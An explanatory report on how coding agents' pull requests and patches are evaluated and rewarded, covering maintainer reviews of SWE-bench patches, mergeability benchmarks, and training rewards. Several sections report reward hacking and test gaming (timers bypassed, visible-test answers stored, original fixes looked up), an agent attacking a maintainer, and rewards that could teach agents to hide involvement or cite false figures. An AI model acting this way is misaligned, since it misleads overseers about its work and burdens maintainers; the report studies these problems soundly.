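Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, sorted 1,221 performance pull requests by agents into ten categories. Projects rejected 36.5% of them, compared with 22.7% of agents' other pull requests. They rejected changes to user interfaces, AI features and performance monitoring most often, and took longest to merge the ones they accepted. They accepted low-level changes, such as compiler improvements, much more often and merged these fastest. The categories differed little in the number of lines changed, so size doesn't explain the pattern.

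The choice of agent might explain it, though. Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level changes, and its users often merge its pull requests themselves. Devin has the lowest acceptance rate, and its share of the changes was largest in interfaces and monitoring.

Qi and colleagues classified fixes by technique instead of by the part of the software they affected, and found no clear overall relationship between technique and acceptance. The main exception was fixes that postponed work until it was needed. Projects accepted 40% of these, compared with 57% of all fixes. They accepted 69% of fixes that reduced memory allocations. The researchers tested many such differences, so one or two could have arisen by chance.

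Still, it makes sense that maintainers would find it easier to approve a change that removes work than one that postpones it. In ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, Copilot replaced two arrays, which the program created for every parameter, with a list of only the parameters that needed checking. A maintainer noted that this code had no benchmark, but said that if the tests still passed, the change "feels straightforward to review". The project merged it after about a week, with 21 lines added and 16 deleted in one file. Postponed work is harder to judge from the diff because the saving depends on how often users never need the work, and Thoth's users always needed it.

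### Speed and the decision to merge

As the rejection threads showed, reviewers ask for a measurement in only about 3% of cases. Some maintainers may have timed the code privately, and many others could reasonably judge a simple change by reading it. But the public record seldom shows that anyone checked the claimed speedup before deciding.

Researchers therefore can't rely on merges to identify successful optimisations. Nine of the 30 merged fixes in the experiment didn't deliver a gain, and maintainers rejected the fixes in sift and kibo even though they did what the agents had claimed.

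Re-running the code would provide better labels and takes little time or money. Qi and colleagues allowed at most 30 minutes per rejected fix. Sehgal and colleagues paid about $0.37 per pull request for an agent to build both versions and write a workload, and the agent succeeded on 91 of the first 150. But *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' optimisation skills, requires expert verification as well as timing, because shortcuts and measurement errors can also produce large measured speedups. Someone also has to know which workload matters. For java-util, an automated check could show a 9% slowdown with four keys or a 4.8-fold speedup with 600.

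## Test-passing patches judged by maintainers

Most benchmarks for coding agents test only whether the code behaves correctly, which avoids the difficulties of timing. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers review patches that had passed one of these benchmarks. Even after adjusting for how often the same maintainers rejected human work, METR estimated that projects wouldn't merge about half of the patches as submitted.

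### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from issues that Python projects have since fixed. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the patch fixes the issue, while the second already passes and checks whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch succeeds if it passes every test, without anyone reading the code.

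The tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue, so they sometimes require details specific to that solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove such cases. The remaining 500 make up the Verified set.

### The experiment

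METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025). They worked in private GitHub copies of their projects, restored to their state before the fix. Judging by the counts for each model, 265 patches had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed the other 31, which had failed, as a check on the tests.

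The maintainers were supposed to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. CI didn't work on the old versions, so the researchers told them the patches had passed automated tests. The researchers also asked them not to demand new tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being mergeable.

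The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, mixed in with the AI patches. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The study improved on a smaller exercise by METR (2025), in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all 47 had already entered the official code. Most of the rest came close, since the maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

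adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

The researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. Based on the counts for each model, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average. Maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, or 31% after adjusting for how strict maintainers are with everyone. The researchers put the gap between the automated and adjusted scores at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points, so maintainers' general strictness accounts for nearly a third of it.

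The published margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 of those patches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, we can't tell how much of that spread comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers.

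It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at their release were included. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones.

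The researchers also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to judge success and 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. These are rough estimates because SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, 8 minutes would become 50 in roughly 8 to 16 months. This assumes that the horizon judged by maintainers grows as fast as other measures of capability, which the study's trend data are too noisy to confirm.

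### Why the maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for requesting changes. "Code quality" covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards. "Breaks other code" meant the patch fixed the issue but damaged something else. "Core functionality" was the most serious reason, because it meant the patch had bugs or didn't solve the problem at all.

Tests try only some inputs, so a patch can pass them and still fail on core functionality. This also happens with security fixes. In *SecProbe* (2026), an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The expert reviewed only patches that a language model had given two very different ratings, so there may have been other incomplete patches.

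The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. On many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus passed them with a patch that maintainers rejected for its quality. The benchmark counted these patches as progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

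### What blind review isolates

In live projects, maintainers often close agents' pull requests without giving a reason, so researchers can't tell whether they disliked the code, distrusted the sender or had no time. METR's design removes most of that ambiguity. The maintainers had agreed to review the patches for an hourly rate, plus a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had little reason to close a patch unread. Each patch addressed an issue the project had already chosen to fix, so nobody had to decide whether the change was wanted. The remaining reasons for rejection concern the code itself and how well it fits the project's standards.

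The blinding was imperfect. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might have remembered a human patch that the project had merged. If that made maintainers more willing to accept human patches, it raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap.

A request for changes is also milder than a rejection. The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise after feedback, whereas the human patches were the final merged versions, often improved at a reviewer's request. In a live project, an agent might have fixed a badly named function within minutes if a reviewer had pointed it out. The researchers therefore don't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

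For the same reason, the study doesn't predict merge rates on GitHub. Projects merged 84% of the Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, but a developer had chosen which work to submit and could correct it before and after submission. The benchmark patches were filtered only by running tests.

### Flaws in the tests themselves

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

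In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One problem involves a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name will fail.

Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. Suppose that they are equally common in METR's three projects, that every model failed all of them, and that maintainers would have accepted the failed patches for them as often as patches that passed. The adjusted acceptance rate would then rise by about 9 points, leaving a gap of about 15 points. Unfair tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

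The audit also found that every frontier model tested could reproduce the human fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. A model that remembers the merged patch will probably write one that passes the tests and that maintainers would accept, so memory may have inflated both scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

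### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. Newer evidence addresses one common complaint about quality, that agents write more code than the job needs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 test-passing patches by 18 models, whose solve rates on the SWE-bench Verified problems they attempted ranged from 64.0% to 89.4%. The researchers undid one block of changed lines at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

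The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. In the code itself, an average of 88.7% of the blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Agents fell 4.5 points behind when the researchers also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as reverting to the developer's version. Agents and people therefore seem to write similar amounts of unneeded code.

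A needed block of code can still be a poor choice. GitButler's maintainer refused a working cache because the project already had another way to store the same values. Goel and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many SWE-bench Verified problems a model solved and how much of its code was needed.

METR's researchers think better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. An experiment in *Learning to Commit* (2026) gives that idea some support. In one setup, agents that had learned from a repository's history wrote patches 69% larger than the project's own, compared with 159% larger for agents that hadn't, and edited more of the same files as the project's developers. But the experiment measured how closely the patches resembled the merged ones, which is only a rough guide to what a maintainer would accept.

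### Benchmarks that score mergeability

Several newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' standards in the score. The most elaborate is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, and each task took them over 40 hours (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The first version had 150 tasks from 36 repositories.

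For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those a patch must meet to be merged. Hidden tests check the patch's behaviour, and other programs check that it builds, follows the style rules and stays within limits on its size and the files it touches. A language model judges qualities such as readability. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. This would catch tests like many of those in the re-run performance fixes, which passed on both the old and new code.

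One task was to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if the project later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

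A patch that clears every blocker receives a weighted share of the points for all the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the published score is an average over five attempts. Suppose two attempts hit a blocker and score zero, and the other three score 90%, 80% and 70%. The average is 48%, although 60% of the attempts were mergeable by the benchmark's standard. FrontierCode scores therefore can't be compared directly with METR's acceptance rates.

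In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks and more blockers:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
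| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The five models' scores differed by at most about 10 points on version 1.1 and by up to 28 points on version 2.0. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention.

These standards may be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the model answer differs from the pull request the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found edge cases that the original missed. An exact copy of the merged code might therefore lose points, much as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches.

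Other new methods judge patches without maintainers. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent studies the repository and writes the criteria, and a language model then grades each patch against them without running any code. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses a language model to rate clarity, design and fit with the repository from 0 to 2, where 0 means a fault serious enough to block a merge. The paper instructs the model to ignore test coverage and unrelated changes. A patch that fixes a bug but also rewrites three unrelated files would lose no points for the rewriting under this method, but it could score zero on FrontierCode.

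## What coding agents are rewarded for

A training reward changes the model, while a benchmark score may influence which model people choose. Both can be based on the same measurement. SWE-bench uses its hidden tests only to grade finished agents, but several training systems compute rewards from similar tests. Other systems have rewarded agents for writing code that resembles a merged patch, satisfying users, or making programs faster.

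### Passing tests

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how an openly released agent, also called DeepSWE, learned from about 4,500 programming tasks. (A later benchmark that Epoch AI follows has the same name but is unrelated.) The reward is simple:

reward = 1 if the patch passes all the selected tests within five minutes, otherwise 0

As in SWE-bench, some of the tests fail on the old code and others already pass. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% after 200 training steps.

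The agent attempts each task eight times, and training compares each attempt with the other seven:

advantage = this attempt's reward − average reward of the other attempts

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If three of the eight attempts pass, each of the three has an advantage of 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, and each failure has 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training would then not favour an attempt that used the project's existing cache over one that added a second cache, as Copilot did at GitButler.

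Together AI noticed one way that passing attempts could teach bad habits. An agent might fix the problem in its first ten steps, edit random files until it ran out of time, and still pass. The team therefore ignored attempts that hit a limit, so only a deliberate submission earned the reward. But an agent that made the same stray edits and then submitted would still get the full reward, as long as no test broke.

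Tests can also filter the attempts a model learns from. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built 2,438 tasks from pull requests in 11 Python projects, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them, and kept 491 attempts that passed the tests. A smaller model trained on those attempts improved from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It learned from everything in a successful attempt, which could include a clumsy design as well as the fix.

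### Resembling the merged patch

Somebody has to set up a working copy of each project before its tests can run. SWE-Gym needed about 200 hours of human work for this. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided the problem by comparing text:

reward = −1 if the answer has the wrong format, otherwise similarity(agent's patch, merged patch)

A standard Python function computes the similarity, which lies between 0 and 1. It doubles the amount of matching text and divides that by the combined length of the two patches. If the merged patch has 200 characters and the agent's version differs by one character, the score is 2 × 199 ÷ 400 = 0.995, even if that character reverses a comparison and breaks the program. A correct fix written another way could score far lower. Even so, the resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

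Of these rewards, this one comes closest to using maintainers' decisions. Wei and colleagues collected about 24 million merged pull requests, removed noisy ones and those from bots such as Dependabot, and kept about 11 million. From these they selected bug fixes linked to an issue. The merged version of a patch includes corrections that reviewers asked for, so imitating it may teach an agent some of a project's habits. But the collection gave the model no examples of rejected requests.

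### Scores from a learned model

A second model can estimate whether an attempt succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained one, called a verifier, to read the record of an attempt and answer yes or no. Its score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The researchers used this score only to choose among finished attempts, not to train the agent. This raised the share of solved tasks from 20.6% with one attempt to 32.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 attempts passed in 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier often failed to select a passing patch. Together AI also used a verifier only to choose among attempts, and combined it with newly generated tests, as *R2E-Gym* (2025) recommends. DeepSWE's solve rate rose from 42% to 59%.

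Pan's verifier was trained on patches labeled by test results, so it learned to predict whether a patch would pass the tests. Its training data didn't identify passing patches that a maintainer would reject.

Users' reactions can cover more than tests do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training on 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's last step. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training then made the approved responses more likely and the criticised ones less likely. On an internal benchmark, the resulting model solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same sessions.

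These engineers had asked for the work, so their replies show what an agent's operator wants. An outside maintainer who receives the resulting pull request isn't part of the conversation.

### Making code faster

For performance work, the speedup can be the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model to rewrite programs for graphics processors (GPUs):

reward = reference time ÷ new time if the outputs match, otherwise 0

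The outputs had to match on 1,000 random inputs. To time a program, the researchers reserved a GPU and ran the old and new versions in random order for 30 minutes. They discarded measurements that varied too much and repeated any unusually large speedup on another GPU. Across 250 tasks, the final programs ran 3.12 times as fast on average. A few very large speedups, up to 120-fold, raised that average, and the median speedup was only 1.42.

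The best-known speed scores for whole repositories come from benchmarks and only grade finished agents. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, give the agent a project and a timed test, then compare its work with an optimisation that an expert had made. They combine the speedups on several tests with a harmonic mean:

overall speedup = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

An attempt succeeds on GSO if its output is correct and it runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version. If a patch made one test 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast, the more common geometric mean would give a tenfold speedup. The harmonic mean would give 2 ÷ (0.001 + 10), or about 0.2, which is a fivefold slowdown.

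*SWE-fficiency* (2025), with 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries, gives partial credit:

speedup ratio = agent's speedup ÷ expert's speedup

Suppose an expert made a function four times as fast and the agent made it three times as fast. SWE-fficiency would give the agent 0.75, and GSO would count a failure. *PERFOPT-Bench* would report a speedup of 3, after hidden correctness tests and an audit of suspicious results. It lists SWE-Perf as another benchmark that gives graded scores for performance repairs in real repositories.

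The first GSO results, from May 2025, are now out of date. The best model then, Claude 4.0, succeeded on under 5% of the 102 tasks, although about 70% of its patches were correct. In the 2026 results from *PERFOPT-Bench*, Codex running GPT-5.5 made 12 programs 8.2 times as fast on average, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 made them 6.7 times as fast. Those programs were deliberately inefficient to begin with, so the figures don't show that agents now match experts on mature code. The figures also come from single runs. Opus 4.7 made one text-processing program 23 times as fast in OpenCode, another agent framework, but barely any faster in Claude Code.

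GSO and SWE-fficiency take their targets from optimisations that experts had already made, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether a function is worth speeding up, which was the deciding question in the matplotlib case.

### When the score rises but the speed doesn't

Even careful timing can miss part of the work. Early in CUDA-L1's training, 82 of the 250 generated programs ran some of their work where the timer didn't measure it. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, but the computation itself was no faster. Other programs postponed work until the timing had finished, made the problem smaller, or reused earlier answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up without an improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

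Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, propose a way to count such cases. The agent works to improve a public score, and the researchers keep a private one that is closer to real use. In an experiment with 43 GPU programs, they recorded reward hacking when:

public speedup > 1 and private speedup ≤ 1

The public score was based on how long the program took to run alone, while the private score was based on how long it took to train a complete AI model that used the program. A failed private run also counted as reward hacking. By this rule, 73.8% of the optimisations counted as reward hacking.

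The rule is based only on outcomes, so the 73.8% can include honest improvements to code that wasn't on a hot path, whose gains disappeared in the complete model. It therefore doesn't show how often the agents cheated. Either way, maintainers get new code to look after and no noticeable gain. Longer searches made the problem worse, widening the gap between public and private success rates from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after 100.

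Sometimes it isn't clear whether a speedup is genuine. One agent in *PERFOPT-Bench* studied how the benchmark's validation program exercised the code, then rewrote the code to suit patterns peculiar to that program. Engineers do something similar when they profile a program under its usual workload and optimise for that. The researchers decided that a real optimisation should still help if the test data is replaced with equivalent data. They added this requirement to the tasks and reran the affected attempts.

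The requirement suits a benchmark of general skill, but a company that runs one fixed workload may want the specialised version. Library maintainers usually need code that performs well across many workloads, because they don't control how people use the library. The binary search in java-util was a legitimate optimisation, but it sped up large maps and slowed small ones, so a score based on either size alone would be misleading.

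Li and colleagues responded to CUDA-L1's tricks by correcting the timer, having found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough. They also had a separate model inspect the code whenever the reward jumped. For each inspection, it received the three most similar examples from a growing database of known tricks. Finally, they limited how much any one result could count:

smoothed reward = (reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

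If the mean speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a speedup of 1.8 receives the maximum reward, and an apparent speedup of 18 receives no more. This cap reduces the damage from an undetected trick, but it also reduces the reward for a real breakthrough. The database is limited in a different way because it contains only tricks that somebody has already found. GitHub users spotted the programs that postponed their work.

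Asking agents to check their own work is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues prompted agents to look for signs of reward hacking after each improvement. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU programs, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

### What tests can't check

Agents can exploit tests too. In the main *SpecBench* experiments, agents wrote whole programs with one set of tests visible and another hidden. In one run, Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in that run, it produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the second program because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

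A gap between visible and hidden tests can also arise without any trick. Another C compiler, which Claude wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the tests used during development never included.

The Qwen Team measured how much shortcuts can distort a test score. They trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the project's original fix. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

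| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor would look better on a count of passing patches alone. The real improvement may be smaller than the improvement in the first row, because the same kind of monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to measure them. A shortcut it missed would count as a clean pass.

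*The Verification Horizon* argues that a good reward has to be practical at scale, reflect what people want, and be hard to fool, and that existing methods usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what people want. A language model can judge more of it, though a stronger agent may learn to exploit the judge. Human experts are good at judging what people want and are hard to fool, but they can't review every training attempt.

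The Qwen researchers note that the real purpose of a repository change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or "maintainer expectations". A pass-or-fail score also can't distinguish a fix for the underlying cause from a workaround that hides the symptom. De Icaza complained about such workarounds in early AI-written fixes to SwiftTerm. The Qwen researchers conclude that no fixed reward will keep working as agents improve.

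### The case for running the code

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and gives more traditional advice. It recommends using test results as the primary reward when a project has runnable tests, and similarity or learned scores only as support.

Tests make a good reward because they are repeatable and their results don't depend on which model is judging. A developer who doubts a failure can check it by running the test, whereas two reviewers may never agree on whether a function is readable. Running tests also costs less than a maintainer's time, although Masud and colleagues class repository tests as expensive for an automated reward. DeepSWE's training ran 512 isolated copies of projects at once, and similar loads had crashed the software that managed them.

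The survey also warns against adding different scores together. Suppose a reward gives 30% of the weight to tests and 70% to similarity. A patch that fails its tests but has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.63. A patch that passes with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44, so training would favour the broken one. Masud and colleagues recommend counting other scores only after the code has passed.

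That is sound advice for ruling out broken code, but it doesn't cover how to rank the patches that pass. METR's maintainers would have refused about half of those.

### Which rejections a reward could detect

The table compares the five groups of rejection reasons with these rewards. The entries are judgements based on how each score is computed, not measured detection rates.

| Reason for rejection | Tests | Similarity to merged patch | Verifier trained on test results | Users' reactions | Speedup if correct |
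|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the code | Yes, if a test covers it | Weakly | Partly | Yes, if the user notices | Wrong output, or slowness on the timed workload |
| Poor fit with the project | No | Partly, through the project's own style | No | Partly, if the user knows the project | No |
| Fault of process | Only an unfinished attempt | Only an unfinished attempt | Only an unfinished attempt | Partly, such as ignored instructions | Only an unfinished attempt |
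| Distrust of the sender | No | No | No | No | No |
| Silence or no clear reason | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is unknown because a silent rejection could have any of the other causes.

Better tests or a better verifier would help with the first row, and perhaps the second, but not with distrust. crewAI received two identical deletions, one from Devin and one from a human developer, and merged only the human's. A score that depends only on the code would be the same for both, so it couldn't have predicted the different outcomes.

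For a similar reason, these rewards don't account for duplicates. In DeepSWE's training, eight attempts at one task can each earn a reward of 1, but a maintainer who received all eight as pull requests would need at most one and have to close the rest.

These rewards also don't subtract anything for the time a reviewer spends. DataFusion merged one change at a fraction of its original length. If both versions passed the same tests, DeepSWE's reward would score them equally. A reward based on similarity to the merged change would score the shorter version higher, but only because the project had already merged it.

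These rewards also leave out a project's rules about who may submit patches. A patch could break matplotlib's rule on beginners' issues or Numba's ban on unsupervised agents and still pass every test. Most of the rewards ignore what the agent does after submitting its work, such as answering a maintainer's question or, as happened at matplotlib, attacking the maintainer. Rewards based on users' reactions do cover a longer exchange, but that exchange is with the person who chose to use the agent.

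Maintainers also reject changes they don't want, but an agent trained only on tasks like those in SWE-RL gets no practice in recognising them. Every SWE-RL task comes from a pull request that a project merged, so somebody had already decided that the change was worth making. For an unwanted change, such as a fix for one of the imaginary bugs in tldraw's issue list, it would be best not to open a pull request.

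## Building maintainers' wishes into training and conduct

An agent rewarded only for passing tests or speeding up code learns nothing about whether anyone wanted the change. The obvious remedy is to reward merges:

reward = 1 if the project merges the pull request, otherwise 0

Training agents on maintainers' merge decisions has advantages. These decisions reflect whether the project needs a change, how well the change fits and who sent it, none of which test results capture. Maintainers also have to look after the code they accept, and GitHub already has a public record of their decisions. But an agent can get more pull requests merged in many ways besides writing better code.

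### What a merge reward would teach

The easiest way for an agent to raise a reward based on merges may be to choose projects that readily accept agent requests. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of performance fixes rises from 33% in repositories that rarely merge agent requests to 84% in those that nearly always do. At those rates, an agent that sent 50 fixes to each kind of repository would get about 58 merged. If it sent all 100 to the second kind, it would get 84 merged, and its reward would rise by more than two-fifths without any improvement in the code.

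It is fine to send work where people welcome it, and Qi and colleagues point agent builders towards repositories that already merge an agent's changes. But doing so would raise the score just as better programming would. In their data, one Android cleaning app accounted for 41 of the closed fixes, all by Codex, and 95% of them were merged. An agent trained on merges would have good reason to specialise in that app. In the extreme case, an agent able to create its own repositories could merge everything it wrote.

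An agent rewarded for accepted pull requests could also raise its reward by submitting them from the repository owner's account. Projects accepted 77% of fixes from accounts that owned the repository, but only 3 of 48 from accounts with no recorded link to it. When users merge an agent's work themselves, the reward would mostly measure whether they keep what they asked for.

Timing would distort the score too. Projects took a median of 1.2 hours to merge a fix and 24.3 hours to reject one. Within an hour, they had made 49% of the eventual merges and 22% of the rejections, or roughly 306 and 106 fixes. The merge rate at that point would be 74%, although the final rate was 57%. Waiting longer helps, but 157 fixes were still open when the records ended. Counting open requests as failures would teach agents to avoid slow projects, while excluding them would give agents a reason to leave hopeless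 requests open instead of withdrawing them.

Most rejections come without a reason, so an agent would also learn little from a reward of zero. It would receive the same zero for an unwanted feature, a duplicate and a good fix that nobody read. More data would average out some of this noise, but collecting it would mean sending maintainers many more pull requests.

Rewarding agents for merged pull requests would encourage them to hide their involvement if hiding it helps requests get merged, which it may. In the infrastructure requests that Barrak and colleagues studied, agents fell further behind people when a request openly came from an agent than when only the commits showed an agent's involvement. Disclosure may not have caused the difference, since developers or other accounts opened the second kind of request. Training would reinforce hiding anyway, because the reward depends on whether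 a request is merged, not why.

The evidence on overselling is more reassuring. Numerical claims appeared in 35% of the descriptions of rejected fixes and 28% of the descriptions of merged ones, so overselling doesn't seem to have won agents many merges so far. But reviewers seldom ask for a measurement, so they are unlikely to catch a false figure. An agent in training would try many styles of description and keep whichever worked, which could include citing false figures.

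### The cost to people who haven't agreed

Training on live projects would also take up a lot of maintainers' time. DeepSWE's training used about 4,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each. Submitting every attempt once would produce 36,000 pull requests, many of them bad. If a maintainer spent ten minutes on each, they would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a far smaller experiment on Linux kernel developers to see whether reviewers would notice deliberately flawed patches. They sent the patches in August 2020 under false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers put the number of incorrect patches at three, apologised, and admitted that they should have found a way to get permission.

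The dispute became public in April 2021, after the same group sent more patches. According to the letter, the group meant these as real fixes, and they came from a separate project that searched for bugs automatically. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, no longer trusted the group and banned the whole university from contributing.

Kernel developers then re-reviewed 435 earlier changes from the university. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that needed fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the official report thanks 85 developers for this work. Reading three bad patches can't have taken long. Most of the work came afterwards, because the developers no longer knew which of the university's changes they could trust.

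LWN's readers disagreed about how serious the experiment was. One thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with the medical experiments that consent rules were written for. Another, who had helped raise the complaint with the conference that accepted the researchers' paper, replied that any harm from an experiment without consent is unethical, "wasted time included". He added that when asking for consent would spoil a study, an independent committee has to decide whether it can go ahead. The second view seems right to methodologists and maintainers alike, because reviewers can't sensibly volunteer their attention without knowing what it will be used for.

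In response to the affair, the researchers withdrew their paper from IEEE S&P 2021, and the conference introduced an ethics review board for the following year. Linux's advisory board recommended that the university review its patches internally before sending them, and that the advisory board and researchers write a guide to good practice.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now include rules that are useful for agents too. Anyone may study public code, commits and mailing lists, but experiments on developers' behaviour need the explicit agreement of each developer involved. Sending a patch counts as interacting with developers, who have already consented to receive contributions made in good faith but not patches that are flawed on purpose.

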